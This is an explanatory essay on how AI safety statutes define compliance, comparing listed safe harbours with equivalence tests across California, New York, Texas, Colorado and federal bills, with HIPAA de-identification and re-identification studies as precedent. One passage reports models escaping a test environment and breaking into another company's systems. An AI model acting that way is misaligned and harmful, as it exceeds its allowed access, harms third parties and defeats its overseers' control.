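# Listed safe harbours and open-ended equivalence tests in AI safety law

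## How a safety statute says what counts as compliance

A safety statute imposes a duty on a company and has to define what counts as meeting it. One method is to list practices. A safe harbour gives a stated degree of protection to anyone who follows a described practice, and legislators often write it as a closed list. The other method is an equivalence test, which accepts any measure shown to protect as well as a stated benchmark. That benchmark, or comparator, can be a listed practice, a product a regulator has already approved, a level of safety or another law.

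Fields such as health privacy and medical devices have used both methods for decades. The methods now matter for artificial intelligence because American states have started to legislate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither act uses a list or an equivalence test for its main duty. A simpler, hypothetical law helps explain what they do instead.

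### One duty, three drafts

Suppose a legislature wants AI developers to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and without any safeguards the developer runs around it. Three drafts of the law impose this duty and differ only in what counts as compliance.

Draft A has a closed list. A developer complies if it does all of the following, and in no other way:

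1. encrypts the weights wherever it stores them;
2. lets nobody copy them without the approval of two employees;
3. caps the amount of data that can leave the servers holding them;
4. records every access and keeps the records for a year;
5. hires an outside firm once a year to try to break in.

The developer's security team works through the five items and keeps records. The regulator's inspector can use a checklist, and has to recognise encryption but not judge whether the company is secure. If a theft ends up in court, the judge decides whether the developer did the five things. Lawyers can still dispute what an item covers, such as whether a backup tape in a warehouse counts as "storage", but these disputes are narrow. The drawback is that a developer that did all five has complied even if its weights were stolen in a way the list doesn't cover. Replacing the yearly break-in test with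 a permanent in-house team of attackers would also put a developer out of compliance, even if it made the weights safer.

Draft B has no list. It accepts any measures "at least as protective as" keeping the weights on computers with no outside network connection. Few companies could sell access to a model they kept that way, so nearly every developer would have to argue that its own arrangement is as good. It would need an analysis of likely attackers, test results and probably an expert witness ready to testify. The regulator would need staff able to understand and challenge this evidence. The judge would also have to decide which attackers the measures must protect against, a question that Draft A doesn't raise. A disconnected computer keeps out a remote hacker but does little to stop an employee from copying the weights onto a hard drive. A networked system with strict copying controls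 might do better against the employee and worse against the hacker. Unless the drafters specify the attacker, the judge has to choose one or weigh the two risks against each other with very little data.

Draft C lists the five measures but lets a developer replace any of them with another measure that is at least as protective. Developers that want certainty can use the list, and the regulator can handle most of them by checklist. But suppose one developer replaces the cap on outgoing data with software that monitors traffic and cuts the connection when it recognises weights leaving. The cap works even against a new method of theft, while the software might catch a leak slow enough to stay under the cap. Somebody has to decide whether the software is at least as protective. This is the same problem as in Draft B on a smaller scale, because the replacement is compared with one measure rather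 than a whole way of storing a model. If the replacement falls short, the judge may also have to decide whether the developer has broken the law or only lost the protection of the list. The EU AI Act is similar to Draft C. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that companies that decline to sign the EU's code of practice must show compliance by alternative adequate means.

### Rules, legal standards and proof

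Draft A is close to what lawyers call a rule, whose content is set before anyone acts, like a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A legal standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content when a court or regulator applies it to what somebody did. Draft B is in between, because the comparator narrows the question but still leaves a court or regulator to decide it.

Most statutes mix rules and legal standards. SB 53 identifies frontier developers by a rule, a training threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions each year. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are the strengths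 of rules. But the act uses a legal standard when it excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was "reasonable under the circumstances", a test no company can fully apply to itself in advance. New York's legislature moved away from legal standards as it revised its bill. An earlier text, summarised in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, required developers to specify "reasonable protections" against critical harm, but the final framework duty has no such phrase.

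The burden of proof, meaning the task of persuading the court, matters more under an open-ended test. If the experts in a Draft B case disagree about whether a networked system was as safe as a disconnected one, and the judge cannot tell who is right, whoever carries the burden loses. In an ordinary civil case that is the side that sued, which must show that its version is more likely than not. Legislators can shift the burden by making equivalence an affirmative defence, whose elements the developer must prove, or by creating a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. SB 53's whistleblower protections shift the burden partway through a case. An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence",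 a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons. Draft B does not assign the burden, so the regulator would probably have to prove that the developer's system was less safe than the benchmark, unless the legislature added a provision placing the burden on the developer.

Timing also affects the judgment. If a regulator must approve security plans before training starts, it compares designs before anything has gone wrong, and the developer has to wait for an answer but gets one. If a court judges only after a theft, the developer can start at once, but the judge already knows that the security failed. That knowledge very likely affects whether the judge finds that the measures were protective enough. In 2023, OpenAI argued openly for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank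 CSIS. The federal executive order of June 2026 provided only for a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government access to models before release.

The same list can also have different effects depending on who sues. In public enforcement, a regulator or an attorney general acts for the state, usually asks for a penalty or an order, and can act before anyone is injured. In a private lawsuit, an injured person asks for compensation and has to connect the injury to what the company did. A legislature could provide that the five measures in Draft A satisfy the regulator but have no effect on a suit by a bank whose systems the thieves attacked with the stolen model.

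### What California and New York enacted

Under both acts, the central duty of a large frontier developer is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, its own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Both acts define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

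The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risks from a company's internal use of its own models. The two acts share their definitions and most of their wording, and differ mainly in the details below. Those details come from the chaptered California text and the final New York text on the New York State Senate website.

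| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, later fine-tuning included | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
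| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggests that the change of verb from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference. She does not address the words "in detail" in her chart, though, and they give some support to METR's reading that New York's version requires a fuller framework.

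Under SB 53, the developer with the weights would have to publish a framework describing its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". It could copy the five measures from Draft A, write two of its own, or describe a general aim of keeping criminals out. After publication, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer failed to do what it wrote, so each developer in effect writes its own version of Draft A for the state to enforce.

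The ten topics are headings, and the company chooses the practices under them, so they are not a list of safe harbours. The acts also contain no equivalence test, because they set no benchmark against which anyone could find a framework too weak. A specific promise is riskier for the company than a vague one. "Two employees approve every copy" is easy to break, and an investigator can prove the breach from the access logs, whereas "appropriate access controls" is hard to break. New York's demand for detail discourages vagueness, and both acts prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer can rewrite an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

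Technical standards, which are specifications or practices published by industry and government bodies, get similar treatment. The best-known examples for AI are ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards. The statutory text is weaker, requiring only a description of how the developer approaches incorporating them. A company that reports using some parts of the NIST document and not others has described an approach. The act penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document" but does not specify how little detail a document can contain and still comply, so it is unclear whether a single sentence would be enough. Gluck finds the same gap on testing, where neither act requires any specific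 test.

The two acts use both methods, but only for paperwork. Under a safe harbour about format, a developer is "deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish a transparency report if it includes the report in a larger document, such as the "system card" that companies publish with a new model. The equivalence test applies to incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services, or New York's new AI office, may designate a federal law whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal law instead, and breaking the federal requirement becomes a breach of the state act. The state office compares two legal texts before anyone relies on the result, which is much easier than comparing two ways of guarding a model.

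Neither state approves anything in advance. New York comes closer in form, because a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contact people. Some substantive review may still follow. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help the AI office review companies' frameworks. The office can also make rules to implement the act, including extra reporting and publication requirements, but the text is unclear on whether it can prescribe security measures. CSIS reports that legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before the final versions. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires a yearly independent audit.

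The sanctions are modest. For a company large enough to face the California penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, although penalties for several violations can add up. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Brookings. California's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also file incident reports. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If nobody was hurt, the developer in the example could have its whole model stolen and not have to report it, unless the theft fell under another part of the definition.

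OpenAI has argued that California's SB 53 leaves too much open. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI called for amendments that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. Under the current act, a developer takes on a specific monitoring duty only if it writes one into its framework.

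Neither act decides how much safety is enough. The legislative findings in both state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section makes due care a duty. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties tied to frameworks and incident reports, and only whistleblowers can bring private suits under SB 53. Both acts also preserve every duty and remedy under other law, which leaves room for the open-ended claims that the framework duty avoids.

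California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought such claims on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes its charge that the company lacked the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide what counted as adequate protection in the summer of 2026. A developer in OpenAI's position could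 offer its safety framework, and proof that it followed the framework, as evidence of care. Unlike the state AI laws that contain safe harbours, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes following the framework a defence.

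## Enumerated safe harbours and the protection they give

Texas and Colorado, unlike California and New York, have enacted protection tied to outside documents such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, though Colorado repealed its version before it took effect. Legislators in other states and one US senator have proposed their own versions. Drafters have copied much of the wording from one bill to the next, but the clauses cover different claims and give very different degrees of protection.

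Congress almost never calls a provision a safe harbour, as Davies points out in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*. Judges and officials usually apply the term later, so a reader has to recognise a safe harbour by its parts.

### The parts of a safe harbour

If the legislature offered protection to developers that adopt Draft A's five measures for guarding model weights, instead of requiring all developers to adopt them, the drafters would have to describe those measures, either in the act or by naming a document such as ISO/IEC 42001. They would also have to state how closely a developer must follow them, because a developer with two missing access logs might "substantially comply" without fully complying. They would have to decide whether the protection covers the attorney general's penalties, suits by injured people, or both. Someone would also have to keep the list current, and a reference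 to the "latest version" of a document would leave that job to its publisher.

The remaining part is the legal effect. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use them to attack a bank, which sues the developer for negligence.

- Under an immunity, the bank's claim fails if the developer meets the conditions, even if the developer was careless in some other way. Judges can often end such a case early.
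- An affirmative defence also defeats the claim, but the developer may need a trial to prove it.
- A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care helps the developer less. The bank can still win, for example with an email in which a security engineer warned of the gap that the thieves used.
- A reduced penalty leaves the developer liable but lowers what it pays.

A mandate differs from a safe harbour because a company breaks the law by not following it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained both. It required deployers, the businesses that use an AI system, to run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, so a deployer with no programme would have broken the law. It also offered a defence to developers and deployers that complied with those documents. A developer that ignored both documents would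 only have lost that defence.

An exemption frees a company from a duty altogether. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, known as HB 149, exempts insurers from its ban on intentional discrimination if they are subject to the insurance statutes on unfair practices. It gives federally insured banks a safe harbour instead, treating a bank as compliant with the ban if it obeys all federal and state banking laws. A bank that breaks one of those laws loses the protection.

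A company does not need approval before it relies on a safe harbour, so it may not learn whether it qualifies until it is sued. A licence, by contrast, is permission that a company obtains before it acts. The Texas act's "sandbox" is similar to a licence in that a company applies to the state and, once approved, can test a system for a limited time without the usual licences. California's SB 813 originally combined the two approaches by giving liability protection to developers that a private body had certified.

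Most safe harbours are voluntary. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, a government system for checking that a new employee may work in the United States. Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, describes it there as a safe harbour, but an employee can also prove the right to work in other ways, such as with a green card. Draft A's list was exclusive. If it were voluntary, the developer that replaced the yearly break-in test with a permanent team of attackers would lose its guaranteed protection but could still argue that it had met the underlying duty of care.

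### What the AI texts protect

| Text | What the developer or deployer must do | Degree of conformity | Claims covered | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Find a violation by internal review while following NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Substantial | Attorney general's actions | No liability | In force since 1 January 2026 |
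| Colorado SB 24-205 | Find and cure a violation, and follow both NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent, or a framework the attorney general names | "In compliance" | Attorney general's actions | Affirmative defence | Repealed before it took effect |
| Washington HB 2157 | Follow NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or, for deployers, a standard of similar rigour | Conformity | Claims under the bill | Presumption | Died in February 2026 |
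| New York S 1169 | Follow NIST or a standard the attorney general names | Conformity | Not a safe harbour | Mandate | Pending in early 2026; outcome unconfirmed |
| Illinois SB 3502, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 | Developers: test, audit and file a data sheet. Deployers: adopt a risk framework | "Consistent with industry best practices" (developers) | Product liability suits | Protection from liability | Pending in early 2026; outcome unconfirmed |
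| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model card, a model specification and known limitations | Card at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers" | Civil suits over errors in professional work | Immunity | No action beyond introduction as of April 2026 |

The Texas clause protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or an internal review, or by following state agencies' guidelines. Only the internal review depends on following a framework. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, likewise classes the clause as a rule about "self-discovery". Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it too broadly, as an affirmative defence for companies that comply with the NIST framework or a similar one. The clause does not protect a developer that follows the NIST profile perfectly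 but first hears of a violation from the attorney general.

The Texas attorney general, who has almost exclusive power to enforce the state's AI act, must give a company 60 days' notice of a violation and cannot sue if the company cures it in that time and documents the cure. The act's self-discovery clause, which protects a company that "discovers" its own violation, therefore matters mostly when the violation cannot be cured, where the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000. The clause does not also require the company to fix what it found, although a court might be reluctant to protect a company that did not. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed any framework, but this presumption has little effect because most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent.

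Colorado's act required more of a defendant, which had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation and that it complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, unless it relied on an equivalent or a framework the attorney general had named. Developers and deployers that met the act's other duties and any rules the attorney general made were separately presumed to have used reasonable care. Both protections applied only in actions brought by the attorney general, so a defendant could not have used them against a rejected job applicant suing under another discrimination law.

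Colorado's 2024 act was never tested. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the legislature had already postponed it from February to June 2026 when a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it. The 2024 act had named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in both its mandatory programme and its affirmative defence, and the replacement removed both provisions. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* reports the end of the mandatory programmes. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that a 60-day notice-and-cure period replaced the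 defence, so under the new law a company that follows neither document can still avoid a penalty by fixing a violation in time.

Washington's HB 2157 was a more conventional safe harbour. As Fryc describes it, a developer or deployer that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have been presumed to conform to the statute, without having to discover a violation first. A proposed amendment would have added the whole EU AI Act to the list, including its provisions for showing compliance by other means. The bill died in the House Rules Committee on 19 February 2026, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026).

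New York's S 1169 requires developers and deployers to have a risk-management policy that conforms to the NIST framework or to another standard the attorney general designates. The list is therefore exclusive, and a company with a better policy of its own would have to persuade the attorney general to designate it as a standard.

Fryc groups the Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills with the Texas act, but the bills would protect against a different and potentially much larger cost. They concern product liability, the law under which people injured by defective products claim compensation, whereas the Texas act creates no private right to sue. To qualify under the bills, a developer would have to test and audit its system and give the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately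 attack the system. Deployers would need only a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards.

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced on 12 June 2025, would give the strongest protection. It is also one of the few texts to use the term "safe harbor", in the heading "Safe Harbor Eligibility". A developer would be immune from civil suits over errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, testing, limits and safeguards, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failure modes.

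The immunity would override state law, but it would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. Senator Lummis's office, in its announcement of the bill (2025), denies that this is "blanket immunity". But almost all the listed practices are disclosures, so a patient harmed by an error that the developer had documented but not fixed would have to seek compensation from the doctor, unless leaving the error in place was reckless. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, showed no cosponsors in April 2026 and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

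### How an open tail reopens the list

HB 149 names one document, the NIST profile for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), but the act applies to almost every kind of AI system. A company that makes credit-scoring software would find much of the profile irrelevant and would probably prefer the general NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Because the clause doesn't name that framework, the company would have to rely on the open-ended wording that allows "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

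The company might instead follow a framework written by its trade association. Read literally, the catch-all at the end of the Texas list requires only that a framework be recognised, and the act does not specify by whom. A weak framework would therefore qualify if it were well known, while a strict but obscure one would not. A judge who wanted to avoid that result could read the catch-all as covering only documents of the same kind as the NIST profile. The judge would then have to compare what the two documents require, which is an equivalence test with the profile as the benchmark.

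Colorado's statute counted a framework it did not name only if that framework was "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's own requirements. For deployers this was close to circular, because one of those requirements was a programme reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A deployer relying on its trade association's framework would have had to prove it equal to a duty defined partly by other frameworks. Washington's bill, in Fryc's account, used similar rigour as the test for deployers, while the proposed amendment would have added a second presumption that required only recognition.

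These equivalence clauses raise the same difficulty as Draft B, although two documents are somewhat easier to compare than two working security systems. A judge may still have to decide whether a framework with strong rules on testing and weak rules on staff training is equivalent to one with the reverse.

New York's S 1169 avoids much of this problem by letting the attorney general add frameworks to the list. The list is closed at any given time, so a company can look up whether its framework is on it. The attorney general's staff would still have to judge rival frameworks, but they would do so once, in advance, for every company. Colorado gave its attorney general the same power alongside an open-ended equivalence test, as well as authority to make rules on how other frameworks could gain recognition. Fryc notes that most of the pending bills do not settle who decides whether a framework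 qualifies.

A listed practice can be judged against what other companies do, even if the list has no open-ended equivalence clause. Under the RISE Act, a model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so the standard depends on what other companies publish. If every large developer shortened its cards, a short card would still qualify for immunity. The requirement to test "consistent with industry best practices" in the liability bills has the same weakness. It also doesn't specify whether a small company's peers include the largest laboratories.

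The law professor Eric Goldman's slides, *Designing Optimal Safe Harbors & Immunities*, recommend few formalities, quick resolution and "no weasel-words". One of his case studies is Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Its key provision is 26 words long. HB 149 offers quick resolution, since a defendant that believes in good faith that it complied can ask for an expedited hearing. But it also uses "substantially", "recognized" and "best practices", which are the kind of words he warns against. They let more companies qualify but reduce the certainty that a list is supposed to provide.

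### Why conduct gathers at the edge

In *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), Morse argued that safe harbours draw companies towards the minimum that qualifies for protection, whether they would otherwise have done less or more. She explains again in *The Dark Side of Safe Harbors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that the chance of a penalty is zero for a company that meets the minimum and jumps above zero for one that falls just short. A company below the minimum therefore gains a lot by moving up to it, while a company already above it gains no further legal protection from the extra effort.

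In an example with invented figures, two developers can each spend $4 million, $6 million or $8 million on security. A theft would cost the larger developer $30 million in damages and the smaller one $10 million.

| Spending | Chance of paying damages | Larger developer's expected total | Smaller developer's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 30% | $13.0 million | $7.0 million |
| $6 million | 12% | $9.6 million | $7.2 million |
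| $8 million | 4% | $9.2 million | $8.4 million |

With no safe harbour, the larger developer does best by spending $8 million and the smaller one by spending $4 million. If the legislature grants immunity to anyone who adopts a list of measures that costs $6 million, both developers can cap their total cost at that amount, so the smaller one spends more on security and the larger one spends less. Together they still spend $12 million. But if damages match the real harm, expected harm rises from $4.2 million to $4.8 million, because the developer facing larger damages is now less careful. With more small developers and fewer large ones, the same list would have reduced harm.

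A stricter list would not necessarily help. If the listed measures cost $8 million, the larger developer does not change its spending and the smaller one continues to spend $4 million, since immunity now costs more than the risk. The strength of the legal protection also matters. A presumption that cut each developer's chance of paying by only a tenth would not change either one's original choice. On this reasoning, the Texas clause, which covers only self-discovered violations and modest penalties, should have little influence on large developers, while immunity from private suits could have a great deal.

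Morse contrasts safe harbours with "sure shipwrecks", rules that describe conduct certain to break the law. Dalhousie University's *Convergence versus Bunching* (2015) singles out her claim that the two create different incentives. For example, a rule that storing weights unencrypted is always a violation would push developers to encrypt them. Encryption would not guarantee compliance, so developers would still have a reason to do more.

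Her clearest example of firms or agencies doing less comes from Texas schools. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency promised not to scrutinise districts in which 8.5 per cent or fewer of students received special education, when the usual share was about 12 per cent. Some districts denied children services they were entitled to under federal law. The policy lasted until 2018, when the federal Department of Education persuaded Texas by letter to withdraw it.

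In Morse's other examples, a voluntary list became exclusive in practice. American securities law has a safe harbour for private share offerings to sufficiently wealthy investors. Companies can lawfully include some less wealthy investors, but the overwhelming majority of offerings appear to be limited to the wealthy. She attributes this to compliance departments, which exist to avoid risk and find a firm line easier to enforce among employees than an uncertain exception. Organisations can also choose who loses out. When universities sought protection under a rule on equality between men's and women's sports, they cut men's wrestling and swimming but not football.

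An AI company's compliance department would probably behave in much the same way, treating the NIST framework as the company's rule and resisting spending on anything beyond it. The effect may be weaker, though. Morse's examples have clear thresholds, such as a percentage of students or an investor's wealth. The NIST framework has no score that separates compliance from non-compliance, so to be sure of complying, a cautious company might do more than it thought necessary. Developers also have reasons other than lawsuits to protect their weights. None of Morse's examples involves AI, and the Texas act is too new to show whether developers are doing only enough to qualify for its protection.

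### Compliance on paper and dangers the list omits

A developer that sells a model to hospitals could adopt every policy in the listed framework and appoint a safety committee that never meets, while nobody tests the model.

Colorado's defence would probably not have protected this developer. The developer had to be "in compliance" with the named documents and to have found and cured a violation through testing, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, and a committee that never meets would not find one. The Texas clause has the same practical safeguard, since an internal review has to discover the violation before the framework matters. The Washington presumption depended only on following the documents, so the attorney general might have had to obtain the committee's empty minutes to show that the developer had never really followed them. The liability bills would make the developer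 submit red-teaming results, which are harder to fake than a policy.

The RISE Act treats compliance on paper differently because it mostly requires documentation. If the developer's model card accurately described very thin testing, the main question would be whether the card was as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If the card described tests that never took place, it would misstate how the developer evaluated the product, and the immunity would not cover a claim based on knowing misrepresentation.

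Suppose a developer follows the framework completely and tests its model thoroughly. Its engineers find that the model recommends dangerous drug doses for small children when a doctor phrases the question in a certain way. The framework does not mention this problem, and the developer keeps selling the model without a fix or a warning.

The strongest argument against an immunity with no exception for knowledge is that it would protect this company. The RISE Act has several exceptions that would probably apply. The documentation given to doctors must describe known failure modes, and a developer that finds a new and material one has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm caused by the failure to update. Silence about a known danger to children might also be reckless. But a developer that warned doctors promptly and still didn't fix the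 problem would probably keep its immunity.

A rebuttable presumption needs no special exception, because the engineers' report is itself evidence that the company was careless. Courts have reached a similar result without an AI statute, and Fryc cites punitive-damages cases against companies that met industry standards but knew of a remaining risk. The effect of an affirmative defence depends on its wording. Colorado's required a cure, so a developer that knew of a violation and did not fix it could not have used the defence for that violation. The self-discovery clause in Texas's HB 149 has no such condition, so if the known fault violated the act, a developer could argue that finding it was enough.

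## How lists have worked in health privacy, cybersecurity and health-care payments

AI safe harbours are too new to have a track record, but several older American safe harbours have one. Federal health-privacy rules let a hospital choose between a list and an open test for the same task. Ohio protects companies that follow named cybersecurity frameworks, much as Texas's HB 149 does for AI. Federal law on payments for patient referrals has a list of safe harbours that regulators have been extending for more than thirty years.

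### Two ways to strip a health record

A hospital may want to share patient records with researchers or sell them to a data company without asking each patient. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) allows it to do so freely once it has de-identified the records. Section 164.514(b) of the rule offers two ways to de-identify records, which the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

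The first route, Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital cuts every date to the year and puts everyone over 89 into one group. It also removes most geographic detail below the level of a state, but can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient.

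A clerk or a computer program can do most of this. The last of the 18 items, however, is open-ended: "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) argues that it covers details that no other item names. For instance, the name of a specialist clinic and a rare diagnosis can help single out one patient among children with cancer. A hospital that has removed the 17 specific kinds of identifier may therefore have more to remove.

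The second route, Expert Determination, is an equivalence test that measures data against a level of risk. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small", and must document the methods and results. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) notes that "very small" has no uniform measure, so each expert sets one. The rule puts no time limit on the finding, although some experts add their own because the risk changes.

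Researchers use the second route to keep information that the list would remove. A 2026 study of weight-loss drugs, *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes refines glucagon-like peptide-1 initiation*, required data on how long patients stayed on treatment, which is hard to work out from years alone. Under an expert's determination, the data kept full dates, but all of a patient's dates were moved back by the same random number of days, between 1 and 31, which preserved the intervals between events. The expert's method was stricter than the list in other respects. It kept two digits of the ZIP code instead of three, and it recorded any body mass index above 40 as "40+", although body mass index is not on the list.

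An expert who has to put a number on "very small" can base it on the list. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* reports that when the organisers of the Heritage Health Prize, a data-science competition, released insurance claims to the public, the risk was kept at or below the risk under Safe Harbor. The list was the benchmark for the open test, so any weakness in the list also affected the test.

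Nobody knows how often hospitals use each route, because neither requires a filing with HHS. Safe Harbor is probably more common, since it doesn't require a statistician.

### What attackers recovered from data that met the list

The list is a response to a particular attack. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts by matching the birth date, sex and ZIP code in supposedly anonymous data to a voter roll. Safe Harbor removes the birth date and ZIP code or makes them much less precise.

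*Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) estimated how well Safe Harbor protects people from being re-identified. The study used census counts for every state and assumed an attacker who already had identifying details for the whole population. If *n* people have birthdays spread evenly over the year, the expected number who share a birthday with nobody else in the group is *n* × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. Among 200 men of the same age and race in one county, that is about 116. A "limited dataset", which researchers can get by signing a contract, keeps birth dates and counties, so the attacker could identify those 116 men. Safe Harbor data, as the study modelled it, shows only year of birth, sex, race and state, so the attacker could not tell the 200 men apart from each other or from similar men in other counties of the state.

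Depending on the state, between 10 and 60 per cent of people were unique in a limited dataset, compared with 0.01 to 0.25 per cent under Safe Harbor. The risk fell further in many states, and to zero in some, when tested with real voter rolls, which often omit some of the fields in these datasets. Even so, 0.25 per cent of a state of four million is 10,000 people, and the share of people at risk under the same Safe Harbor list was 25 times as high in the most exposed state as in the least exposed.

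Kwok and Lafky tried to re-identify real patients in 2011. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report anonymized under EMA*, they compared 15,000 regional hospital admission records, de-identified under Safe Harbor, with a marketing database of 30,000 records. They found 20 suspected matches, of which two were correct, or about 0.013 per cent of the hospital records. An attacker without the answers could not have told which two were correct.

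Other attackers were much more successful when they had more information. *Risks to Patient Privacy* matched hospital data from Maine to news stories about accidents and illnesses. It identified 28.3 per cent of the people named in the stories using the data as the state released it, and 3.2 per cent after redacting the same data to meet the Safe Harbor standard. This is probably the cleanest measure of what the list achieves, since only the redaction changed. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues correctly identified about a quarter of the records in a subset of one environmental-health study, using demographic facts as well as facts the list does not cover.

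These rates range from 0.013 to 25 per cent because they are shares of different things. Kwok and Lafky's denominator was a hospital's whole file, while the Maine study counted only people whose misfortunes had already been in the news. Rates can also mislead when the data never met the list's requirements. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* checked each attack for this, because re-identifying people in poorly prepared data reveals little about how well a proper method works.

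### Language models and the free text of clinical notes

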